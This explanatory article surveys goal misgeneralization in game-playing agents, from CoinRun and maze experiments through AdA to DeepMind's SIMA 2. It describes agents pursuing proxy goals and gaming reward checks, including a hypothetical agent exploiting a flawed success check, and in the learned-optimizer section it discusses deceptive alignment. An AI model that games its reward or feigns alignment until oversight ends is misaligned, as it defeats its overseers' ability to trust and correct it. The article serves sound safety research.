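# Language-model agents trained in 3D game worlds and generated worlds: which misalignment lessons from earlier agents carry over

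## What these agents are and which lessons are in question

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body or character in a simulated or physical world. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an embodied agent for 3D video games. It receives the screen image and a written instruction, and outputs key presses and mouse movements. The paper that introduced it, the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), describes a demonstration in which a user tells the agent to go to the house colored like a ripe tomato. The agent writes a short line of reasoning that identifies the red house down the street on the right, and walks to it.

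Suppose every red house in an agent's training had stood at the end of a street. Walking to the end of the street would have succeeded as often as walking to the red house, so nobody could tell from the training scores which of the two the agent had learned. They could find out by testing it with a red house in the middle of the block. Researchers have seen earlier agents, which learned from scratch in simple games such as CoinRun, skillfully make their way to where the reward used to be. SIMA 2, by contrast, started as Gemini, a Google model that had learned from large amounts of text, images and video before it played any game. It is still partly an open question how much of what researchers learned from the earlier agents applies to this newer kind.

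### How an agent learns to act

An agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to turn what it perceives into actions. In current agents, the policy is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with internal numbers that training adjusts.

One way to train such an agent is imitation. People play the game while software records the screen and their key presses, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar key presses on similar screens. Another way is reinforcement learning, which doesn't need demonstrations. The agent tries things out, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score may come from a verifiable reward, which is a programmed check, such as whether a message appears on the screen, or from a reward model, which is a second model that scores the agent's behavior. Imitation and reinforcement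 learning both select for behavior and don't directly specify the network's goals, so neither can distinguish between two policies that act alike throughout training.

The agents also differ in what they have learned before they train in a game. An agent that learns from scratch starts with random parameters, so everything it learns about doors or colors comes from its own game, whereas a pretrained model has already learned about them. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a pretrained vision-language model that developers have trained further to output actions. SIMA 2 is a VLA whose game data came mainly from recorded human play, and its training also included reinforcement learning.

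An agent trained in a single world may memorize it, so developers vary the worlds. In procedural generation, an algorithm creates a new level for every attempt. A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will perceive after each action, so it can serve as a simulated environment. SIMA 2 has practiced in worlds that one such model, Genie 3, generates on request.

### Three ways to miss the red house

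A hypothetical example helps distinguish some failures that look alike. Designers train an agent in thousands of generated towns and reward it for reaching the red house, which is always at the end of the street. Then they put it in a town where the red house is halfway down the street and the last house is gray.

The agent may walk into a fence and stay there because its skills did not carry over to the new town. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of incompetence a failure of capability generalization.

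The agent might instead steer around the fence, cross the road safely, pass the red house and stop at the gray door. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. The intended goal is the one the designers want the agent to pursue, here reaching the red house. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same reward in training, here reaching the end of the street. The new town is a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

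In the remaining version, the designers' check mistakenly counts a success whenever red fills most of the screen, and the agent has found a red mailbox next to its starting point and stands with its face against it. This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment without doing the intended task. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by how well the agent scores on its training reward. The mailbox agent scores high, while the agent at the gray door scores badly. Designers who watch only the reward would notice the failure at the gray door at once but could miss the one at the mailbox for a long time.

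The distinction between a wrong goal and no goal needs more care, since almost any behavior fits some goal or other. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. Under one, the path comes from an agent that maximizes some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. Under the other it comes from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing, averaged over the possible devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths,

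$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau).$$

Both sides of the test could be computed in a small grid world. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that ran to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route. The computation is intractable in large environments, so nobody can apply the test to a 3D game as it stands.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a more usable definition, which also covers systems that learn without rewards. It has two conditions. In the new situation, the system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, meaning that a little further tuning would bring them out. Its behavior must also fit some other goal but not the intended one. A "goal" here is a description of behavior. Saying that the agent's goal is to reach the end of the street means that it acts as a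 good solution to that task would act. It doesn't imply that the network contains a desire or a stored target.

Shah and colleagues also describe the two failures in older terms. Outer misalignment is a gap between what the designers want and what they reward, as with the mailbox. Inner misalignment is a gap between what training rewarded and the goal the agent acquired, as with the gray door.

### The learned-optimizer hypothesis

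The idea of inner alignment began with a stronger claim about what happens inside a network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle only as a result of its designer's optimizing. On this view, most neural networks resemble the bottle cap. But training might also produce a network that runs a search itself, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search may differ from the one that training rewarded. The paper's toy example is similar to the red house. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red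 objects that are not doors.

Why would training produce such a thing? Their main argument concerns variety. Let *P* be the total optimization that training can spend, *N* the number of different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and *x* the optimization that the network performs for itself when it meets one of them. Building a network capable of that costs training *f(x)*, and the remainder has to stretch over all *N* situations. Each situation then receives

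$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, and a network that does its own search as it runs becomes the better option. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Its weak point is the count *N*, because a hundred games may amount to only a few situations if walking toward a visible object works in all of them. They also suspected that a learned optimizer would tend to pick up proxies before better objectives, because a proxy such as "avoid pain" takes less computation to use than the distant result it serves. They worried most about what they named deceptive alignment, in which the optimizer understands what training rewards and complies only until it expects no further modification.

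For several years the mesa-optimization hypothesis had no clear example. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can happen without any internal search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer by analyzing the internals of a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning. Certain channels of the network's memory store its plan by marking the squares along which a box will later move. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, prunes the ones that hit a wall, and strengthens the best path until it suppresses the alternatives. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the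 37 other channels. The network's internal values differ harmlessly from its training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The values ignore path length, and the network ends up on short paths only because these connect to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist, but add that nobody has settled whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. Because they studied a small network trained on a single puzzle, their result also does not test the argument from variety.

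### Five questions for each case

The work on earlier agents suggests five lessons. Each can serve as a question to put to a newer system.

1. Can a competent agent pursue a proxy goal that coincided with the intended goal in training? Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions, a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that goes along with the reward there. Nearly every realistic task meets both. What the agent then learns depends largely on which goal is easier to pick up, and proxies often have the advantage, because they rest on simpler features or pay off more often.

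2. Does variety in training help only where it separates the two goals? A designer can generate ten thousand towns with different fences and weather and still put every red house at the end of the street. Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments on procedurally generated games made for teaching general skills, and that variety alone did not prevent the failure. Robot policies give a hint of the same thing: in *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never saw the instruction did nearly as well as one that did, except where a single scene came with several possible tasks.

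3. Do goals learned early survive later training? This matters more for the newer agents, which pass through pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning in turn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small maze agents to seek one colored shape and then, in many cases, another, and afterward offered them pairs of objects in more than 250 test environments. A liking for the features of the first goal persisted after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. Where the two goals shared a feature, the old preference grew stronger and held back the learning of whatever was new. These networks all learned from scratch, and both stages were reinforcement learning, so the result says little directly about what pretraining on text leaves behind.

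4. Does optimization find errors in the reward or in the simulator? The mailbox is an error in the reward. An agent that practices in a generated world under the eye of a reward model depends on two learned components, and a flaw in either could pay better than the task.

5. Does training across many tasks produce a learned optimizer with its own goal? SIMA 2 trained in ten environments, which is the direction in which the formula above points. Watching the agent play cannot answer this one, because being an optimizer is a property of a system's internal structure. Somebody has to look inside, as Taufeeque and colleagues did.

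### Two expectations

Pretraining and explicit instructions plausibly remove much of the problem. An agent trained from scratch has to infer its goal from rewards. SIMA 2 is given its goal in words, and it learned what words like "red" and "house" mean before it was trained on games. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although its game data were only in English, so its ability to interpret instructions cannot come from the games alone. The SIMA Team contrast this with the brittleness of the first agents trained from scratch. Instructions also add useful variety to training. If users ask for the red house, the blue house and the nearest tree on the same street, an agent can no longer succeed by always walking to the end of the street. Shah and colleagues list pretraining and more diverse data among the partial remedies, but caution that designers have trouble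 foreseeing which kinds of diversity will matter.

The opposite expectation is that further training teaches a more capable system the same shortcuts. Understanding an instruction and acting on it are different skills, and agents learn the second mostly from the game data, where coincidences such as the end of the street would occur. Models also sometimes follow a pattern over a stated goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large pretrained language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, Gopher still asked "What's 6?"

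Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Tool Use* that reinforcement learning can add such shortcuts to a pretrained model. They trained a language model on 500 factual questions, which call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In one version, every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. When they put the tag on school mathematics problems after training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% and 84.4%), so a reward for correct answers would barely have reflected the habit. Adding tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training had little effect. The model had improved a good deal on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues infer that a model learns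 a shortcut only to a tool it has learned to use well.

This is a shortcut in the choice of means rather than a wrong goal, because the model was still trying to answer the question. Another result complicates both expectations. When the researchers put the programming tags on the factual questions, the model learned the pairing, but unneeded searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The strong effect required a tag whose meaning suggested searching, which the model had learned in pretraining. Prior knowledge may therefore make an agent less likely to rely on arbitrary coincidences, such as a house's place on the street, but more likely to rely on plausible ones, such as looking for every knife in a kitchen.

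The two expectations differ on what SIMA 2 will do in the town with the gray house. If the agent's words control its actions, it will stop halfway down the street. If the game training left a shortcut in the part of the agent that acts, it could write that the red house is its target and still walk past it.

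## CoinRun and later experiments with agents trained from scratch

CoinRun, a simple platform game, is a close counterpart to the town with the red house. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure whether an agent's skills carry over to levels it has never played. The character starts at the far left, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. An algorithm generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The obstacles differ from level to level, but the coin is always at the far right.

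### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent from scratch on 100,000 such levels, for 200 million time steps. Its input was the screen's pixels, and its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. It learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

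A success rate alone would understate this failure, because a character that keeps running to the right bumps into many coins on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a trivial program that only moved or jumped to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one test level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

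Shah and colleagues also tested whether their agent relied on the coin. They made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost exactly as much reward as before. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so it may have kept a weak tendency to move toward the coin.

A small change in training prevented most of the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and larger percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every training level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. With the coin fixed at the end, their agent had failed despite a pool of almost 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. An agent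 can learn whether the coin or the end of the level matters from a coin placed a few steps before the wall, but not from new monsters and platforms, however many there are.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the agent after its original training. They let it wander without reward through 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and an algorithm called ACE compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. ACE produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture of each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method requires access to the new kind of level before the agent is used. ACE is also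 proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it produces its candidates. Two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, work at the company Aligned AI.

### Two proxies in one network

When Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's network, they found that what it had learned was messier than the goal "go right". Their training method gives the network two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's moves.

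The researchers collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, which seemed tied to the wall at the end.

Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned a different proxy than the critic that trained it. They point out that such a mismatch could give the actor a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct one. An agent's internal value estimates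 therefore may not show which goal its behavior pursues.

### Cheese, keys and shields

CoinRun might be a special case because "go right" is so easy to learn, so Langosco and colleagues also tried other games. In one, a mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Spreading the cheese over larger regions around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, well after the corner had stopped being a perfect predictor. The small amount of variety that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

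In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The designers' reward was correct, but it didn't determine which object the agent would choose, because the target in training had always been both yellow and a line.

The keys-and-chests game is closer to ordinary tasks, because its proxy is something the agent needs. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of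 them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. Keys were a means to the reward, but the agent pursued them even when they were no longer useful.

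Shah and colleagues produced a similar hoarder without altering the game, by letting an agent play for longer than it had in training. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. When it played for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone and didn't do this. The first agent had itself created the situation that exposed its hoarding, by destroying the monsters.

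### The misled follower

The experiments above used flat, simple worlds, and in most of them the researchers arranged the coincidence on purpose. Shah and colleagues also report a case that nobody had designed to mislead the agent. The agent moved through a 3D world with obstacles and had to visit several colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes and that it did not know at the start. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. Its input included its past reward, so it could in principle notice a mistake and try another order.

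During training, a partner bot often walked the correct route. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone if the partner disappeared. The agent received no reward specifically for following, although a side task trained the network to predict where the partner was.

In the test, the partner was an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The intended behavior was to follow it at first, notice the penalty and start exploring. Instead, the agent kept following, skillfully avoiding obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, which would usually have scored near zero.

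For contrast, Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down. It then got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, but it lost little reward, less than a competent agent with the wrong goal.

The case also shows that giving an agent the relevant evidence may help little. The agent received the penalties as input, but because every partner in training knew the way, an agent could do well by ignoring the penalties and following its partner. The suggested remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that the agent learns when to follow.

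### Choosing levels by regret

These remedies depend on somebody knowing which kind of variety to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether the training process could pick out the useful levels by itself. Their answer relies on regret, which is the difference between the score that the best possible policy would get in a level and the score that the agent gets there. If *V(π; θ)* is the average score of policy *π* in level *θ* under the intended goal, the regret is

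$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes. In 999 of them the cheese lies in the corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese both earn 1 point. In the remaining maze the cheese lies elsewhere, and a mouse that goes to the corner earns nothing. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 in 999 mazes and 1 in the last. Its average loss is

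$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.001.$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average score but never reaches the exact maximum. If it stops within 0.001 of the best average, it may stop at the mouse that goes to the corner. If that mouse is later placed in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, its loss rises from 0.001 to 1 point per maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than the error that training tolerates, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as good enough. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

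If an adversary chooses the mazes to maximize the mouse's regret, it presents the odd maze every time, because the mouse has no regret in the 999 ordinary ones. The average loss then rises from 0.001 to 1. Even an adversary that presented the odd maze only half the time would raise the loss to 0.5, 500 times the original. Once the mouse has learned to go to the cheese, its regret in the odd maze falls to zero, and the adversary has to look for another weakness.

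The minimax regret objective is to keep a policy's worst-case regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within a small error of this optimum also stays within that error of the best score under the intended goal, whatever mix of the available levels it meets later. An adversary that looked for low scores could waste training on levels such as a maze where nobody can reach the cheese, since every policy scores zero there. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that looks for regret gains nothing by choosing it.

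Real training methods only approximate this ideal adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them. One stores levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains on those with the highest estimates. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited ones that produce high regret. They compared both methods with ordinary training in three small grid games. In the first, the cheese usually lay in the corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none.

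With ordinary training, agents pursued the intended goal once about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that had worked in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these three games. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible score in every level, produced agents that pursued the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

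That exact knowledge came from a program that solved each maze, and nobody could write such a program for a complicated 3D game. The practical alternative uses the highest score the agent has ever reached in a level as an estimate of the best possible score. In keys and chests, the distinguishing levels contained few chests, so the agent rarely reached a high score by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. As a result, ACCEL with this estimate chose the wrong levels and did worse than ordinary training.

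An adversary that only replays levels also can't choose one that the generator has never produced, and the regret-based methods eventually failed too when distinguishing levels were very rare. ACCEL could start without any distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If it is wrong there, the adversary may concentrate training on the levels that teach the wrong thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say more varied levels could come from simulators, world models or Genie, a predecessor of the model that generates worlds for SIMA 2.

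### Training in stages

The agents described so far each went through one stage of training, whereas SIMA 2 went through several. In their main analysis of training in stages, Brown and Young compared 108 maze agents. Twelve learned to seek a single object, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these that trained for a second stage on a red or black object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

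Afterward, the researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either, over 100 attempts. The 24 objects they used made 276 pairs and included some with a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

Brown and Young first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Training hadn't required this consistency, since the agents in the main analysis had only trained with one object in the maze at a time. The figure measures how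 consistent the agents' choices were, not how well Brown and Young could predict those choices from the agents' training.

The preferences usually followed shape more than color. The network in the maze with the yellow gem had followed color more, so such tendencies seem to depend on the network and the images. The first stage of training had a lasting effect. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds.

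This persistence is less surprising because the second-stage mazes contained only a red cross. They never tested the agent's preference for blue diamonds, so training put no pressure on that preference. The result therefore supports only the limited claim that later training doesn't reliably erase an earlier goal if the old and new goals never conflict during that training. It doesn't show how much of the earlier goal persists when they do.

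Brown and Young built a small model of how preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each color and each shape, and calculates an object's value from its color and shape. It then simulates each stage of training. If the agent trained on a red cross, the simulation raises the values for "red" and "cross" until the object as a whole reaches a certain value. The next stage starts from the resulting numbers.

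Simple arithmetic shows why this reproduces the main findings. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, that all values start at zero and that training stops once the goal object is worth 1. After training on a red diamond, "red" and "diamond" are worth 0.5 each. When the agent then trains on a red cross, the object is already worth 0.5 because it is red, and the simulation divides the remaining 0.5 equally between "red" and "cross". "Red" ends at 0.75 and "cross" at 0.25, whereas both would have ended at 0.5 if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. The earlier training has therefore made the shared feature stronger and the new one weaker. "Diamond" is still worth 0.5 because the red cross does not have that feature.

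The actual model also has settings for how strongly each feature drives learning and how much one feature is confused with another. Brown and Young fitted these settings once for all 298 agents in their full data set, including those trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The fitted model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases. When they excluded attempts in which an agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%. The model's errors were hardly larger for training histories left out of the fitting.

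A version that considered only the last stage of training did clearly worse, which confirms that the first stage matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model (87.10%). Order made a visible difference when two goals shared a feature, but explained little overall. All the agents were small image-processing networks in 8-by-8 mazes, each trained only once, so the numbers themselves are unlikely to carry over to large models.

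### AdA: an agent that learns while it plays

All the agents described so far had largely fixed habits by the time they were tested. DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), learned from scratch in a far more varied 3D world, and it learned to work out new tasks as it played. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. Under one such rule, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, and a purple cube appears. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to find them by experiment. The main pool contained 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games.

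AdA plays a task several times in a row. Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Training rewards AdA across all the trials, so using early ones to find out how things work can increase its total reward. During testing the network's parameters stay fixed, so AdA can learn about a new task only through its memory. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning has produced a network that carries out its own learning procedure.

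In one test task, bringing the wrong pair of objects together makes them disappear and leads to a dead end. AdA tries different combinations in the first trials, finds the one that works, and then repeats it more and more efficiently. It improved with additional trials on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with human players on 30 tasks they had designed by hand. It improved about as fast as the people did, but failed on a few tasks that people could solve. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever came up in training.

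AdA supports part of the learned-optimizer hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that great variety in training favors networks that work out more for themselves in new situations. AdA does this, and agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million. To speed up learning, Bauer and colleagues also selected training tasks by estimated regret, using a variant of the replay method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested as a way to prevent wrong goals.

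However, an agent can learn how to learn without acquiring a separate inner goal. AdA receives a coded description of the goal as input and earns reward only when that goal is met. Because the goals change from task to task, a crude habit like always seeking the yellow sphere would have failed in training. But AdA also receives its previous reward as input. Its experiments within an episode could serve the described goal, whatever has just produced reward, or something else that accompanies both, because the three always coincided in training.

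Researchers could distinguish between them by describing one goal to AdA while rewarding another, and then observing which goal it gets closer to in later trials. The paper's main experiments don't include such a test. They also don't examine whether the network searches through plans internally, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban. Training taught AdA to predict its own rewards a few steps ahead, so the network contains estimates of reward by design. But the CoinRun agent had such estimates too, and it still ran through the wall where they were highest.

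Bauer and colleagues also let a skilled teacher control AdA's character in the first trial, and AdA did better in the following trials than it did without the demonstration, although they had not trained it to learn from demonstrations. Researchers would need a teacher who demonstrates the wrong solution to test whether AdA, unlike the follower among the colored spheres, gives up a bad example once the rewards stop.

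## SIMA 2: a language model trained to play 3D games

SIMA 1, which DeepMind presented a year after AdA, received its goals in ordinary English instead of a code that its designers had built for one family of tasks, as AdA had. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the aim was an agent that follows a user's instructions in any 3D world, using the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a person, rather than high game scores.

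### SIMA 1 and the agent without instructions

In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained SIMA 1 to imitate contractors playing in more than ten environments, from simple research worlds to commercial games such as No Man's Sky. Most of the agent's tasks took less than about 10 seconds. Some of its vision components were pretrained on images and video, but it learned language from scratch, so it could only follow instructions made of words that appeared in its game data.

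Such an agent can seem to follow its instructions without using them. If it stands in front of a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, it may cut the carrot because there is little else to do there. Abi Raad and colleagues give this example and recommend trying several instructions from the same starting point. They also trained a second agent that received no instructions in training or testing. Its success rate shows how often an agent can succeed through plausible behavior alone. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA 1 and 60% for experienced human players. It also did much worse than SIMA 1 across the seven environments used to compare agents.

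So the instructions did steer SIMA 1, but the comparison can't show what the agent took them to mean. If training always put the red house at the end of the street and the well in the middle of the square, an agent could learn to walk to those places whenever an instruction mentioned the house or the well. It would easily beat an agent without instructions, but it would still walk past a red house halfway down the street. To detect this, testers have to put objects in different places from where they were in training.

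Some of SIMA 1's tests come close to doing so. In the research worlds, many tasks included distractor objects, and an attempt failed immediately if the agent interacted with one. Other tests interrupted the agent with a new instruction to see whether it would switch. People who judged videos of the commercial games were told to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions. This rule also lowered the scores of the human players, who sometimes opened the wrong menu first. But Abi Raad and colleagues report success rates without breaking down the failures by what the agent pursued instead.

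SIMA 1 also needed help to give its instructions enough weight. While it played, the researchers computed its scores for the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerated the difference. If *s* is the score that the network gives to an action, the adjusted score is

$$s(\text{image, instruction}) + \lambda\,[\,s(\text{image, instruction}) - s(\text{image})\,].$$

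Suppose the network scores walking forward at 2 with or without the instruction, but scores turning left at 1 without it and 3 with it. If λ is 1, walking forward stays at 2 and turning left rises to 5. Without this correction, SIMA 1 did noticeably worse in the research worlds, though still much better than the agent without instructions. This suggests that with imitation alone, the scene influenced the agent's actions too much.

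### From the screen to the keyboard

SIMA 2 replaces most of this machinery with a single language model, Gemini Flash-Lite. The SIMA Team chose this small, fast version of Gemini because an agent in a running game has to react quickly. The model receives recent video frames, the instruction and what it has written so far, and it produces text. The text may contain reasoning that the user doesn't see, a reply to the user, or actions in a fixed format, which an ordinary program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. Like a human player, the agent has no access to the game's internal state.

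The first stage of training is imitation. Most of the data are recordings of people playing in three research worlds and seven commercial games. The team cut these recordings into short segments with one instruction each. They also mixed in some of Gemini's original, non-game training data, which they found crucial for preserving abilities such as dialogue and reasoning.

Players produced the instructions in two ways. Some played freely and afterward described what they had done. Others worked in pairs, with a "Setter" watching the game and telling a "Solver" what to do next. Gemini models later added more labels.

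SIMA 2 was supposed to reason, but recordings of play contain no reasoning. So the team selected a relatively small number of high-quality recordings of someone successfully carrying out an instruction, and had the larger model Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for them. They call this bridge data, because it connects language with action. Some of the examples include steps with no action, which teach the agent to stay still once it has finished.

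The second stage is reinforcement learning in the same ten environments. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a success check that provides a verifiable reward. The agent can also earn a reward by correctly answering a question about the scene. Some tasks also have shaped rewards, which guide learning by rewarding more than final success. The team added them to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control, but the *SIMA 2* paper doesn't specify what they reward.

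### Openings for a proxy goal

A description that a player adds after free play may match the recording but miss the player's purpose. Someone who crosses a valley to reach a treasure chest might later label part of the recording "walk to the river". The SIMA Team acknowledge that these labels have no causal link to the player's intent. Because the player was responding to the scene and the label came later, the scene alone will often predict what happens next. A network can then imitate the recording quite well while making little use of the label. The robot policies in *LangForce* did not need their instructions for the same reason.

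The pairs of players avoid the first difficulty because the Setter's instruction causes the Solver's actions. They avoid the second only when the Setter asks for something the Solver would not otherwise have done.

The reinforcement learning tasks vary in the same respect. For most of them, the team placed people at random points in a game and asked them to suggest several things a player could do from there. This variety makes it harder for an agent to succeed by doing the obvious thing. The team then added tasks automatically by running its success checks over the recordings of human play, finding the moments when a player had completed a goal, and pairing each moment with a nearby game state. In these added tasks, the player was probably already heading for the target, so an agent could often earn the reward by continuing with whatever the scene suggests.

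The success checks are another possible source of error. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state to outside programs, so many checks detect words on the screen, sometimes combined with colors or particular key presses. A message about wood normally means that the agent has collected wood. If the same message can appear for another reason, an agent may earn its reward without doing the task, like the agent with its face against the red mailbox.

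For its evaluations, the team has made these checks stricter. An earlier version counted a success as soon as the right text appeared, so an agent told to open a certain menu could have passed by flicking through all the menus until the right one came up. Where appropriate, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, which requires the agent to stop there. The team reasons that this selects for more intentional behavior, since an agent that pauses seems to treat the task as finished. In some tasks, the agent also fails if it does too much after finishing. Other tests give the agent several instructions, each only after it has completed the one before, and count a success only if it completes them all.

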